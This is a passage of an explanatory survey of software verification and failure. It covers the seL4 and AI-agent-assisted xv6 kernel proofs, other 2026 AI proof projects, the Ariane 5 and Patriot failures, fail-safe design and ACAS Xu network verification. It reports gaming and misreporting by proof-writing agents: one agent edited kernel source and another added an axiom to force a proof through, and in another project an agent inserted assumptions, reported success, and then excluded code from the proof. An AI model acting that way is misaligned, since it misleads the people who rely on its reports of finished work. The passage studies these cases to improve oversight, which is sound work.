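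DARPA, the American defence research agency, tested this approach on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot, in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS). Engineers rebuilt its mission computer's software on seL4, separating critical functions such as flight planning from outside communications and from Linux virtual machines running older programs. They concentrated their formal analysis on the parts an attacker was most likely to reach. The helicopter made successful test flights with this software.

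A team of professional attackers then tried to compromise it. They started with full control of a Linux virtual machine, as if they had already broken in, but could not escape it or disturb the rest of the system. The same team had successfully attacked the original versions of the programme's test vehicles.

*Provably Trustworthy Systems* presents this as a sign that the design is realistic, not as proof that it is secure. The attackers' failure is good evidence because they began with access that a real intruder would first have to gain, but it is evidence only about containment. The kernel can stop a compromised program from using memory or equipment for which it has no capability, but not from misusing the capabilities it needs for its job. A mistake in the flight-planning software could therefore still have endangered the helicopter.

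## The xv6 kernel, proved with AI agents in 2026

In 2026 two MIT computer scientists proved an operating-system kernel of roughly seL4's size in 102 days. They designed the proof, and AI agents wrote it. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) describes the project, which they first published in September and extended in October.

xv6 is a small version of Unix for university courses. It has 6,657 lines of C and assembly code and was not written to be verified. Kaashoek and Zeldovich fixed bugs and removed a few debugging features but otherwise left the code almost unchanged. Unlike seL4, xv6 keeps its file system and device drivers inside the kernel. The proof also covers eight processor cores running at once, whereas the first verified seL4 ran on one.

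The proof is about the machine code that the compiler produces, so it does not depend on the compiler being correct. It uses the official model of RISC-V, an open processor design. Kaashoek and Zeldovich added models of shared memory, the disk, the serial port and power failures. The combined model includes the caches for instructions and address translations. The seL4 proof had assumed that seL4 handled these caches correctly.

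### What "echo hello world" guarantees

In Unix, the echo command prints whatever words follow it. The main theorem is that when a user types "echo hello world" at the console, the system can print only "hello world" or one of a few listed errors, such as the kernel running out of memory.

Many things have to go right for this short guarantee to hold:

1. The kernel starts up and runs a program called init, which starts the shell, the program that reads commands.
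2. The shell receives the typed characters through the serial port and asks the kernel to make a copy of the shell.
3. The copy asks the kernel to replace it with the echo program, which the kernel must find on the disk and load into memory.
4. Echo asks the kernel to print the words, and the kernel sends them to the serial port.

The theorem holds for every possible order of work on other cores, device interrupts and power failures. Any mistake in memory protection, locking or the disk driver that could put a wrong character on the screen would make the theorem false. The October version also covers commands that save files and pass text from one program to another. For example, if a user saves the word "again" in a file and restarts the machine, a search of that file for the letter "a" must print "again".

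The theorem limits what the system may print but does not require it to print anything. A kernel that froze at start-up would satisfy it, so Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran xv6 in an emulator to confirm that the words appear. They have not proved that programs keep making progress, or that one program's data cannot leak to another. If a user overwrites the shell with junk, the theorem guarantees only that the kernel's own data stay consistent.

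Rocq checks the proof, but not whether the theorem is worth having. To judge that, a person must read the definitions behind the theorem. These come to 4,627 lines, of which 1,591 describe what the console may show, and they depend on a processor model of another 21,212 lines.

### How a failed proof exposes a bug

Suppose two cores each add one to a shared counter that holds 5. If both load the 5 before either stores its result, both store 6 and one addition is lost. Programmers prevent this with a lock, which only one core can hold at a time.

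Kaashoek and Zeldovich used concurrent separation logic, a method of proof based on ownership, because eight cores can order their steps in too many ways to check one by one. Code may change memory only while it owns that memory. The counter belongs to its lock, so a core gains ownership of the counter by taking the lock and gives it up by releasing the lock. For the code that runs in between, the proof can treat the counter as if no other core existed.

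If a programmer takes the wrong lock, the proof gets stuck. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found in this way that a routine for cleaning up after a finished process changed the record of its parent without the lock that protects it. Altogether they found ten bugs in the kernel and one in grep, a search program that comes with it:

| Part | Bug | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| File system | Marked a deleted file's record as free while still using it | A file created at that moment could leave the record unusable until a restart |
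| File system | Allowed users to look up and create files in deleted directories | Kernel crash |
| File system | Did not limit how many names a file could have | The count wrapped round to a negative number, and deleting a name crashed the kernel |
| File system | Did not log a write that failed partway | The file's contents could later change back |
| Scheduler | Switched interrupts back on too early | A core could go to sleep and miss a process that was ready to run |
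| Program loading | Did not clear old instructions from the cache | A core could run instructions from an earlier program |
| Processes | Changed a parent record without the right lock | Conflict with another core using the record |
| Serial port | Let two routines send characters without coordinating | Overflow of the port's buffer |
| Start-up | Did not switch on a processor feature that the kernel needed | Failure on hardware that follows the RISC-V standard |
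| Kill command | Marked an unused process slot when given the number 0 | A future process died as soon as it started |
| Grep | Treated a line of 1,023 or more characters as the end of the file | The rest of the search silently did not happen |

Ten bugs in 6,657 lines is 1.5 per thousand lines, close to Holzmann's rule of thumb of one per thousand for ordinary software after testing. Not all of them mattered in practice. The start-up bug was harmless on the emulator, the only place anyone had tested xv6, because the emulator turns the feature on automatically. The serial-port bug came from a deliberate compromise that let students print debugging messages even when their own mistakes had left a lock stuck.

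Kaashoek and Zeldovich noticed the kill bug because they had to write down what the command does, and an accurate description was absurd. The bug broke none of the kernel's internal rules.

The proof also exposed an error in the official RISC-V model, which allowed one core to restore a memory mapping that another had just removed. To look for more errors in their trusted base, Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran 77 small tests on an emulator, a real RISC-V board and a simulated processor. They found 35 differences from the model. One of the more serious was that the model's disk always completed requests in order, while the emulator's disk sometimes reordered them, so a valid proof about the model might not apply to the machine. They corrected the model and repaired the proof.

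### What the people did and what the agents did

Kaashoek and Zeldovich typed 6,058 prompts, which together had about three times as many words as their paper. Half the prompts had 13 words or fewer, and a typical one told the agent to finish a particular proof. The agents ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in up to eight sessions at once. The agents wrote about 1.27 million lines, and other tools generated the remaining 330,000.

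The longer prompts contained the design decisions. People planned the framework, chose the abstractions and worked out which locks should own which data, because the agents were bad at all of this. In the file system, for example, the agents first wrote specifications in terms of the raw contents of disk blocks, which became too long and fragile to work with. The agents finished the proofs only after Kaashoek and Zeldovich made them write the specifications in terms of files and directories instead.

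Agents sometimes spent days adding lemmas without getting closer to a proof. Kaashoek and Zeldovich blame themselves, because in each case they had not fully understood the problem they had set. Each time, they stopped the agent, discarded its work and wrote a more precise goal. Three parts of the proof took three attempts each.

The function specifications alone came to 85,030 lines, but people did not have to check them all, because Rocq would reject the final theorem if two of them conflicted. This safeguard works only if nobody changes the theorem, the program or the assumptions, and the agents sometimes changed them.

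One agent was trying to verify the routine that allocates a record for a new file. The first bug in the table made the proof impossible, but the agent had not noticed the bug. On one attempt it changed the kernel's source code to make the proof work. On another it added an axiom, a statement that Rocq accepts without proof. The code change was discovered because agents had no permission to change the official copy of xv6, and the axiom was discovered because an automatic report lists every axiom the theorem depends on.

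Neither safeguard caught a problem with the theorem that was supposed to show that files survive a crash. The theorem was true but empty, because it assumed that every restart began with a fresh copy of the original disk. An agent had recorded this problem in a long design document that nobody read in full. Kaashoek and Zeldovich learned of it near the end of the project, when they asked whether all the work was done.

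### Comparison with seL4

| | seL4, first proof | xv6 |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code proved | 7,500 | 6,657 |
| Lines of proof | about 200,000 | 1,597,440 |
| Lines of proof per line of code | 27 | 240 |
| Person-years, whole project | 25 | at most about 0.6 |
| Cost per line of code | $362 | about $12 |

The person-years for xv6 assume that both authors worked on it throughout: 2 × 102 / 365 ≈ 0.56. They paid less than $3,000 for Claude subscriptions. At the seL4 team's rate of $139,000 per person-year, the cost per line was

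(0.56 × $139,000 + $3,000) / 6,657 ≈ $12.

This excludes the cost of rented cloud computers, which Kaashoek and Zeldovich do not give. The subscriptions were flat-rate and may have cost less than the computing they covered. The agents took in 174 billion tokens (short pieces of text), nearly all of which repeated material they had already processed.

The xv6 proof took less work than its 240 lines of proof per line of code suggest. Only about 725,000 lines of the proof, or 109 per line of code, are about the kernel itself. The rest describe the hardware, cover the user programs or came from tools. An agent later translated the whole development from Rocq to Lean, another proof checker, and the result was half as long.

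AI accounts for only part of the more than 40-fold saving in labour. The seL4 team spent about 11 of its 25 person-years designing and writing the kernel and building general proof tools. Kaashoek and Zeldovich started with a finished kernel, a ready-made processor model and Iris, a version of separation logic that researchers had been refining since 2015. Kaashoek had co-written xv6, and both had spent years verifying file systems. But even excluding design, coding and tools, seL4 took about 14 person-years, or 25 times as much labour as the xv6 proof.

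The two projects also proved different things. The xv6 theorem does not cover leaks between programs, which the seL4 team also left for a later proof. But xv6 has several cores, a file system and a disk that writes directly to memory, none of which the seL4 proof had to handle.

Agents also made the proof easier to maintain. Any change to xv6's source moves addresses throughout the machine code and breaks many proofs. Kaashoek and Zeldovich updated the kernel 26 times, and the median repair took 35 minutes of agent time and two prompts. The longest took 12 hours, after a change that added a check to the code. Most of these changes were small, so the repair times are weak evidence of how much work a major new feature would take.

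### Other proofs by AI in 2026

AI used to prove only a minority of the theorems in most tests on real software. *Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming*, the tutorial for the proof language F*, dates the change to late 2025, when models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 became available inside programming tools.

Two groups trained small models on existing seL4 proofs and tested them on seL4's theorems. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, proved 51.67 per cent of 660 theorems. The best earlier result, on a different set, was 27.06 per cent. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, proved 77.6 per cent of another set, and their system cut the effort of experts who worked with it by 79.8 per cent on average. The test sets differ, so the percentages do not show which system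 is better.

General-purpose agents have since done better. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) gave Claude Code 4,257 lemmas from the core of Iris, one at a time, with up to 30 attempts at each, and it proved them all. The human proofs have been public for years, so the model may have seen them in training. People had also already done a large part of the work by breaking the theory into lemmas and stating each one correctly.

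Other projects started with less. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026), Paraskevopoulou had Claude Code prove that one stage of a compiler preserves the meaning of programs. Human experts had taken several months to write the proof for a closely related stage. Using that proof as a template, the agent did most of the main proof in two days. In *SafeJIT* (2026), agents supervised by one researcher wrote a just-in-time compiler, which produces machine code while a program runs, and a proof that extends to that machine code. The first version took about ten working days.

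AI proofs can be shorter than human ones. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) compares two sets of proofs for the same specifications, 27,993 lines written by an agent and 33,502 by people. The agent relied more on automatic solvers, so its shorter proofs are not necessarily better.

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) claims the largest saving in labour. At the German security company secunet, agents wrote and verified most of a 77,700-line collection of encryption and communication software. The prover accepted all 49,280 proof obligations; Line 14 had 27,800. Philipp estimates that supervising the agents took 20 to 40 times less work than comparable verification by hand.

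That estimate rests on one case. A junior developer had taken about six weeks, or 240 hours, to write and verify an encryption scheme called FrodoKEM, while supervising an agent took about six hours. Philipp lowers that factor of 40 to 20 to allow for reviewing the work and preparing the agent's instructions, and he calls the comparison illustrative only. Most of the collection has a much weaker guarantee than seL4. The proofs show that the code never overflows a number or reads outside an array, but only a few components are proved to compute the right answer.

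### Proofs of the wrong thing

Some of Philipp's fully proved software was wrong. The agent's FrodoKEM code packed two bits into each number, which is correct for the smallest version of the scheme but not for the larger ones. Every proof succeeded and the code passed the standard tests for the smallest version, so only the tests for the larger versions exposed the error.

In SSH, a protocol for secure connections, the agent swapped two items in the formula for the encryption keys. The proofs succeeded and the two computers appeared to connect, but OpenSSH, an independent program, could not read the first encrypted message. Nobody had specified the order of the items, so the prover could not check it.

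The agent also took advantage of weak checks. When it could not prove part of another encryption scheme, it inserted commands telling the prover to assume the missing statements, then reported success. A human reviewer caught this, and Philipp banned it in the agent's instructions. The agent later excluded many pieces of code from the proof. Philipp could not ban this entirely, because some code, such as the part that communicates with the operating system, has to stay outside the proof.

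*Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to deciding what to prove. It criticises OSS-Verify, a project by Anthropic and the company Theorem that applied AI proof to 123 open-source libraries. OSS-Verify avoids writing new specifications by using fuzz harnesses, which are programs that developers had already written to test their libraries with random inputs. An agent proves that the harness does not crash on any input below 64 megabytes.

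Lim and colleagues use a small invented library to show what this can miss. The library holds 64 bytes of data, and a program reads 40 of them and then requests 40 more. Only 24 remain, but the library compares the request with the full 64 and copies 40 bytes, reading 16 past the end. A typical harness reads only once, so the proof that it never crashes is correct, but any program that reads twice can trigger the bug.

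Narrow theorems can still be useful. OSS-Verify found hundreds of bugs, including some that random testing would probably have missed. Agents can also help with specifications. In *Proofs Promptly* (2026), Microsoft researchers Ioannidis, Swamy and colleagues report that the expert's job had shrunk to describing the problem in ordinary language, reviewing the specifications that agents wrote, and occasionally supplying an important invariant. Reviewing is the hard part to delegate, because an agent that misreads a standard can repeat the mistake in the specification, the program and the tests.

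Lim and colleagues used agents to write broader harnesses for 29 libraries, then checked them by hand. These harnesses make calls in any order the library permits, so a proof would cover every program that uses the library properly. Such proofs are harder because they must cover call sequences of any length. Some of the saving in projects like OSS-Verify therefore comes from proving less.

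## Ariane 5 and other failures outside the conditions designed for

The proofs of Line 14's software applied only to track data with certain properties, and seL4's proofs only to certain configurations. Every kind of assurance has limits like these, and code that works in the conditions it was designed for may fail outside them. The first flight of Ariane 5, a European rocket, is the best-documented example. On 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds into the flight sequence, the rocket veered off course at a height of 3,700 metres, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to a number that was too big for the memory that programmers had set aside for it.

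### Code from an older rocket

Ariane 5 carried two identical inertial reference systems, which measured its orientation and movement. The main computer steered using data from one while the other ran alongside as a backup. Their design, especially the software, was almost unchanged from Ariane 4.

Before launch, such a unit has to work out which way is down and which way is north. This calculation, called alignment, makes sense only while the rocket is standing still. Ariane 4's software nevertheless continued it for 50 seconds after switching to flight mode late in the countdown. This let controllers halt the countdown in its last few seconds and restart it without repeating the alignment, which took 45 minutes or more. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need it, but the feature stayed, presumably because nobody wanted to change software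 that worked.

As a check on the alignment, the software calculated a value called horizontal bias, which depended on the unit's horizontal velocity. It stored the value as a 64-bit floating-point number, which can be enormous, then converted it to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. On Ariane 5's flight, this happened:

1. The horizontal bias in the backup unit passed the limit 36.7 seconds after the command to ignite the main engine. The conversion failed, and the unit's computer shut down, as its specification required after any such error.
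2. About 0.05 seconds later, the active unit shut down for the same reason.
3. The active unit sent out diagnostic data as it failed, and the main computer treated this as flight data.
4. The main computer swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go, to correct a deviation that had not occurred.
5. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel. The force of the air tore the boosters loose, which triggered the self-destruct system.

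The alignment calculation would have stopped by itself about ten seconds later.

### Why the code was safe on Ariane 4

The original developers had checked every operation that could cause this kind of error and found seven variables at risk. They protected only four because they had a target of using no more than 80 per cent of the computer's capacity. They left horizontal bias and two others unprotected because they believed physical limits or a large safety margin would keep the values small enough.

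They were right about Ariane 4, which could not gain enough horizontal velocity in its first 40 seconds of flight to bring the value near its limit. Ariane 5 accelerated harder and followed a different path, so its horizontal velocity built up five times as fast.

As on the Cambrian line, a formal proof would have helped only if it led someone to question an assumption. A proof that assumed Ariane 4's maximum horizontal velocity would have succeeded, so someone would still have had to compare that figure with Ariane 5's trajectory.

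The Inquiry Board found that the project's partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the requirements for the inertial reference unit, so the supplier never tested the unit against it. The unit's specification did not list its operating limits either. Engineers had planned to include real units in simulations of the whole flight, but in 1992 they decided to use software stand-ins, partly because they considered the units already fully qualified. After the accident, investigators ran the real software with data from the lost flight, and it failed in the same way.

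The backup unit did not help because it ran the same software, just as the shuttle's four identical computers could not protect it from a programming error. The board blamed the shutdown rule on a habit in the Ariane programme of planning only for random hardware faults. When one unit has broken, it makes sense to switch it off and use the other, but here the rule switched off two working units that could have kept sending their best estimates. The corrections listed in the European Space Agency's statement *Ariane 501* (1996) included stopping the alignment after lift-off, keeping the processor running after a fault, and testing the units with real trajectories.

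### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. A Patriot air-defence battery was guarding the nearby air base, but its radar searched for the Scud in the wrong place and the battery never fired.

The US General Accounting Office's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) describes how far the Army's use of the Patriot had departed from its original design. Engineers had designed it to shoot down Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about 1,500 miles per hour, and to operate for only a few hours in one place to avoid detection. In the Gulf, crews left it in fixed positions to defend against Scuds, which flew at about 3,750 miles per hour. The battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours.

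The Patriot's computer counted time in tenths of a second and multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 is a recurring fraction, 0.000110011001100…, much as one third is in decimal, and the computer cut it off to fit a 24-bit register. According to the University of Toronto's *Two disasters caused by computer arithmetic errors*, this made the stored value too small by about 0.000000095. There are 3.6 million tenths of a second in 100 hours, so the calculated time was behind by

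3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds.

A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time. (GAO's figure is 687 metres, although the Scud speed it gives elsewhere implies about 575.)

But a slightly slow clock should not have mattered. The computer predicts where a missile will be next using only the time between two radar pulses, and an error of one part in a million makes no practical difference to that. Skeel explains in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* that when programmers adapted the Patriot to faster targets, they added a more accurate way to convert the clock's count into seconds, but used it in only some of the half a dozen or so places that needed it. The computer therefore subtracted a slow time from an accurate one, and the result was off by the full 0.34 seconds. The incomplete change limited how long the system could safely run. A battery that moved every few hours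 would hardly have been affected.

The Army had two weeks' warning. On 11 February it received Israeli data showing that after eight hours of operation, the area the radar searched had shifted by 20 per cent. The Patriot could not track a Scud once the shift reached 50 per cent. The shift grew in proportion to time, so the limit was

8 hours × 50 / 20 = 20 hours.

Army officials did not do this calculation, because they assumed other users were not running their systems for so long. They corrected the software, and on 21 February they told users that "very long run times" could cause a problem, without saying how long that meant. Restarting the system would have taken at most 90 seconds and removed the error. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

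Accurate timing might not have saved the soldiers. Skeel mentions serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all.

### NASA's survey of 55 incidents

Two famous accidents are poor evidence of how software usually fails. *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, by Lorraine Prokop, NASA's technical fellow for software, classifies 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023, including both accidents. Over two years, two NASA teams searched mission archives, aviation reports, books and other sources for cases in which software behaved unexpectedly and different code might have led to a better outcome. They included every credibly documented aerospace case they found, along with six well-known medical and commercial ones. Spacecraft and launch vehicles account for 39 of the 55, and aircraft for only eight.

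The teams then asked the same questions about each incident:

| Question | Incidents answered "yes" | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Did the software give wrong output, rather than none? | 47 | 85% |
| Could adding code have prevented the incident? | 22 | 40% |
| Was it an ordinary programming error? | 10 | 18% |
| Was it unforeseeable with reasonable effort? | 9 | 16% |
| Would restarting the computer have fixed it? | 4 | 7% |

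An incident can appear in several rows. Prokop's abstract gives 16 per cent for programming errors, but her results and her list of incidents give 18.

The first row matters because a computer that goes silent is easy to detect. Many systems have a watchdog timer, which restarts a computer that stops responding, but it does not detect a computer that responds promptly with wrong answers. NASA reports that its software team now advises engineers to rely less on restarting and to plan for wrong output as well as crashes.

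The 22 cases of missing code are a problem for testers, who usually check existing code against written requirements. In 2007, F-22 fighters on their first overseas deployment lost navigation and communications when they crossed the 180th meridian, near the International Date Line. The weather was clear, so the pilots could follow their tankers back to Hawaii. Prokop asks whether anyone could have been expected to write a requirement about the date line, and suggests that a test imitating the real flight would have been a better way to find the error.

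These percentages are rough. Prokop calls several of the categories subjective, and some of her classifications are debatable. For example, she does not count Ariane 5 as a case of missing code, although adding the protection that four other variables already had would have prevented the failure. She counts the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as unforeseeable, although MCAS relied on a single sensor and engineers routinely plan for sensors to fail. The percentages also depend on the sample. In *Software Error Incident Categorizations in Aerospace* (2023), Prokop used 47 of the same incidents and judged 20 per cent unforeseeable and 36 per cent due to missing code.

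A larger limitation is that the survey includes only failures. Without a count of the missions on which the software worked, it cannot show how often aerospace software fails or which methods prevent failure. The small share of programming errors could mean that programmers rarely make them, or that testing removes most of them before flight. The second explanation is more likely, because most of the defects that the seL4 proof exposed were simple slips, even though the programmers were highly skilled.

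### Writing down the limits and monitoring them

Engineers can't assure software for every possible condition, so they state the conditions it was built for, monitor whether the system is still within them, and give it something safe to do when it leaves them.

Ariane 5 and the Patriot both failed at the first step. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board wanted every mission-critical device to come with a statement of its limits. It also told engineers to look for hidden assumptions in the code about the values it would receive and check them against those limits.

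*Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) describes a long-established aircraft design in which a simple monitor checks the output of a complex program. If the output looks wrong, the monitor disconnects it or marks it as invalid. Engineers can develop the monitor to Level A, while the complex program might need only Level C. This works because the monitor is simple enough to verify thoroughly.

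Fenn and colleagues also consider the case where the complex program is a neural network. Checking that its output is within a plausible range may not be enough, because a plausible value can be unsafe in some circumstances. The monitor may also need to recognise conditions in which the network performs badly. Each additional check makes the monitor more complex and harder to verify, which reduces the advantage of having it.

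A monitor that only blocks bad output leaves the aircraft without the program's function. If the aircraft needs that function, engineers can add a backup that takes over. In the simplest version of this design, the main program has to detect its own failure and hand over control. Ariane 5's units did detect a fault, but their backup had the same flaw.

### Safe states

The computer scientist Hermann Kopetz calls a system fail-safe if it can detect a failure and quickly reach a safe state. A fail-operational system has to keep providing at least a minimal service despite the failure. Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021) found in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* that engineers use both terms inconsistently. Kopetz also points out that a safe state is a condition of the thing being controlled, not of the computer. Shutting down may be a reasonable response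 for a faulty electronic unit, but it was disastrous for Ariane 5, which relied on such units for guidance.

Stopping a train usually makes it safe, and railway engineers have relied on this since the nineteenth century. IEEE's *Fail-safe Systems* describes signals designed to show "stop" if a wire broke or a relay failed. Flight Safety Australia's *Parallel tracks* explains that the Westinghouse brake of 1872 applies itself when air pressure in the brake pipe falls too low, so a leak stops the train. The coded processor on Line 14 follows the same principle. The software's designers don't have to find a good response to every fault, as long as the equipment can detect the fault and apply the brakes.

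An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so something has to keep controlling it until it lands, whatever goes wrong. For this reason, the A320 has several flight-control computers with different software. Having to keep flying also makes it much harder to respond to conditions nobody foresaw.

A spacecraft in a stable orbit can often switch to a safe mode, in which it maintains power and communications and waits for instructions, but during a landing it has no time to wait. In 2019 the Israeli lander Beresheet crashed on the Moon after its computer repeatedly restarted during the descent and the engine shut down.

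Fallbacks are also designed for particular conditions. Stolte and colleagues cite the International Atomic Energy Agency's view that a component is fail-safe only for a stated kind of failure and situation. In 2016, the Japanese space telescope Hitomi failed in a way its fallbacks did not cover. In Prokop's account, it miscalculated its orientation and fired its thrusters in the wrong direction, which made it spin faster. The fail-safe that should have stopped the spin relied on the same wrong orientation. While starting safe mode, controllers then sent a faulty command that accelerated the spin further, and Hitomi was lost.

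### When engineers can extrapolate

Some machines have worked the first time in conditions that no test could fully reproduce. Steven Byrnes's essay *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* gives the example of a sensor and electronics package on NASA's Parker Solar Probe, which launched in 2018 to fly through the Sun's outer atmosphere, the corona. The engineers could test for heat and radiation on the ground, but they could not try out the package in space, let alone in the corona. Byrnes, who worked as a physicist at the firm that built the package, recalls that it worked very well. He was not on that project, and his evidence covers only this component.

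Byrnes describes how his colleagues gained confidence in such devices. They knew exactly what the device had to do, such as measure a quantity at fixed intervals with noise below a given level. They also knew what temperatures, vibrations and other stresses it would face. They modeled how the whole device would perform from the properties of its parts, then compared the predictions with measurements from many different tests. They could therefore discover a problem even when the device passed a test, because an unexpected reading meant that the model had left something out.

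Byrnes argues in a reply to a reader that if a device's conditions of use differ systematically from those of testing, engineers need to understand the device well enough to extrapolate from one to the other. AI researchers call such a difference distribution shift. Approaching the new conditions gradually is not always a substitute for that understanding. If people fear that a nuclear weapon of a certain size might ignite the atmosphere, setting off one a tenth of that size and then one a fifth of it does not help unless a theory connects the small tests to the large one.

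Such extrapolation can also fail in fields that engineers know well. Three of the nine incidents that Prokop judged unforeseeable involved errors in predicting how air would affect a vehicle:

- In 1965 the Gemini 3 capsule landed 84 kilometres short because it produced less lift than wind-tunnel tests had indicated.
- In 1994 the first Pegasus XL rocket went out of control because its autopilot relied on a faulty aerodynamic model, and a safety officer destroyed it.
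- In 2001 NASA lost the X-43A, an experimental aircraft, when its booster failed. Engineers had relied partly on models inherited from earlier Pegasus rockets, and these overestimated the safety margins for the new trajectory.

The general physics was well understood in all three cases, but the models of the particular vehicles were wrong. Parker's engineers had the advantage of a narrower task and could test their models against each of the main stresses separately.

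People knew enough physics and had enough data to predict both the Ariane 5 and Patriot failures, but nobody did the calculations. Engineers could have calculated the horizontal bias from Ariane 5's planned trajectory, and the Israeli data were enough to work out the Patriot's 20-hour limit.

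## ACAS Xu, a small neural network with proved properties

The makers of certified aircraft software can trace each line of code to the requirement it serves, but nobody can do this for a neural network. Its behaviour comes from thousands or billions of numbers, called weights, which a training program adjusts until the network's outputs match a set of examples. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) still proved that some small networks obey particular rules. The networks were prototypes for ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision.

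### From two gigabytes to three megabytes

ACAS Xu's developers first stored its advice in a table. For each arrangement of two aircraft, the table scored five possible advisories: a gentle or sharp turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed. The best advisory was the one with the lowest score. The table took up more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concern that it might not fit on certified aircraft hardware.

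The developers therefore trained neural networks to imitate the table. The scores depend on seven quantities. The developers limited two of these, the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, to five and nine values, and trained a separate network for each of the 5 × 9 = 45 combinations. Each network calculates the scores from the other five quantities: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. A network has 300 units in six layers and about 13,000 weights. If each weight takes 4 bytes, the 45 networks need

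45 × 13,000 × 4 ≈ 2.3 million bytes,

which agrees with the reported size of less than 3 megabytes.

Engineers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. But distances, angles and speeds vary continuously, so a network could still give a wrong advisory for an input between two tested ones. Katz and colleagues wanted proofs that covered every input in a given range.

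### Checking every pattern of units

Each unit in these networks multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results, plus a constant. If the total is positive, the unit is on and passes the total to the next layer. Otherwise the unit is off and outputs zero. This kind of unit is called a rectified linear unit, or ReLU.

Katz and colleagues illustrate their method on a network with one input *x*, two units and one output *y*:

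h₁ = max(0, *x*), h₂ = max(0, −*x*), *y* = h₁ + h₂.

Suppose *x* is always between −1 and 2, and we want to prove that *y* never exceeds 2. Once we fix which units are on, the network does nothing but add and multiply by constants. The question then becomes a linear problem, which standard methods solve quickly. Two units have four patterns:

| Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Inputs that produce the pattern | Output | Largest output |
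|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | 0 to 2 | *x* | 2 |
| off | on | −1 to 0 | −*x* | 1 |
| on | on | only 0, at the boundary | 0 | 0 |
| off | off | only 0 | 0 | 0 |

No pattern allows an output above 2, so the property holds for every input in the range. If *x* could go down to −3, the second pattern would include *x* = −2.5, which gives an output of 2.5. The search would then return −2.5 as a counterexample.

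A third unit would double the number of patterns to eight. With 300 units there are 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far too many to check one by one. Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so few researchers expect to find a method that always solves it quickly.

Their program, Reluplex, avoids checking most of the patterns. It calculates limits on each unit's input, and these often show that the unit must be on or must be off. In the example, if *x* were between 1 and 2, the first unit would always be on and the second always off, leaving one pattern. Reluplex also first solves the linear problem without enforcing the on-or-off rule, then repairs any unit that breaks the rule. It splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case for a unit only after repairing that unit five times. On the ACAS Xu networks, splitting about a tenth of the units was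 often enough to settle the others.

### What Reluplex proved

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. They expressed each one as limits on the inputs and a comparison between the output scores.

| | Property | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Clear" scores below a fixed limit if the other aircraft is distant and much slower | 45 | True for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 |
| 2 | "Clear" is never the worst advisory in those conditions | 36 | True for 1, false for 35 | 23 |
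| 3 | Never "clear" if the other aircraft is close ahead and approaching | 42 | True | 8 |
| 4 | Never "clear" if it is close ahead and flying away more slowly | 42 | True | 3 |
| 5 | Sharp right if it is near and approaching from the left | 1 | True | 5 |
| 6 | "Clear" if it is far enough away | 1 | True | 50 |
| 7 | No sharp turn if vertical separation is large | 1 | No answer | not given |
| 8 | "Clear" or gentle left if vertical separation is large and the last advisory was gentle left | 1 | False | 11 |
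| 9 | Sharp left if it is nearby, even if the last advisory was gentle right | 1 | True | 28 |
| 10 | "Clear" if it is far away (a different network from property 6) | 1 | True | 6 |

(The hours are totals for all the networks that gave an answer.)

The two properties were false for different reasons. For property 8, Reluplex found an input on which the network's output differed from the original table. The developers had already seen this discrepancy in simulations and planned to retrain the network. For property 2, the researchers decided that the networks' behaviour was acceptable and the property was too strict. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so after a turn they may rate "clear" as the worst option even when the other aircraft is far away.

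Retraining changes a network's weights, so the old proofs no longer apply. Repeating them takes only computer time, whereas a change to seL4 could require its team to spend months working on the proof.

### What the tools can do now

Researchers have compared verification tools in an annual competition since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu cases, each within the 116-second limit. These cases include property 7, on which Reluplex had run out of time. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, often needed about two seconds per case.

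The best tools now rely heavily on calculating limits. In the two-unit example, if *x* is between −1 and 2, then h₁ is at most 2 and h₂ is at most 1, so *y* is at most 3. This limit is correct but too loose to prove that *y* never exceeds 2, because it ignores that h₁ and h₂ cannot both be large. Splitting on the first unit proves it, since *y* is at most 2 when that unit is on and at most 1 when it is off. The winning tool uses tighter limits than these and checks many cases at once on a graphics processor.

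It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main part of the competition. Its results on four sets of networks show that size is a poor guide to difficulty:

| Networks | Weights in each | Inputs | Cases solved |
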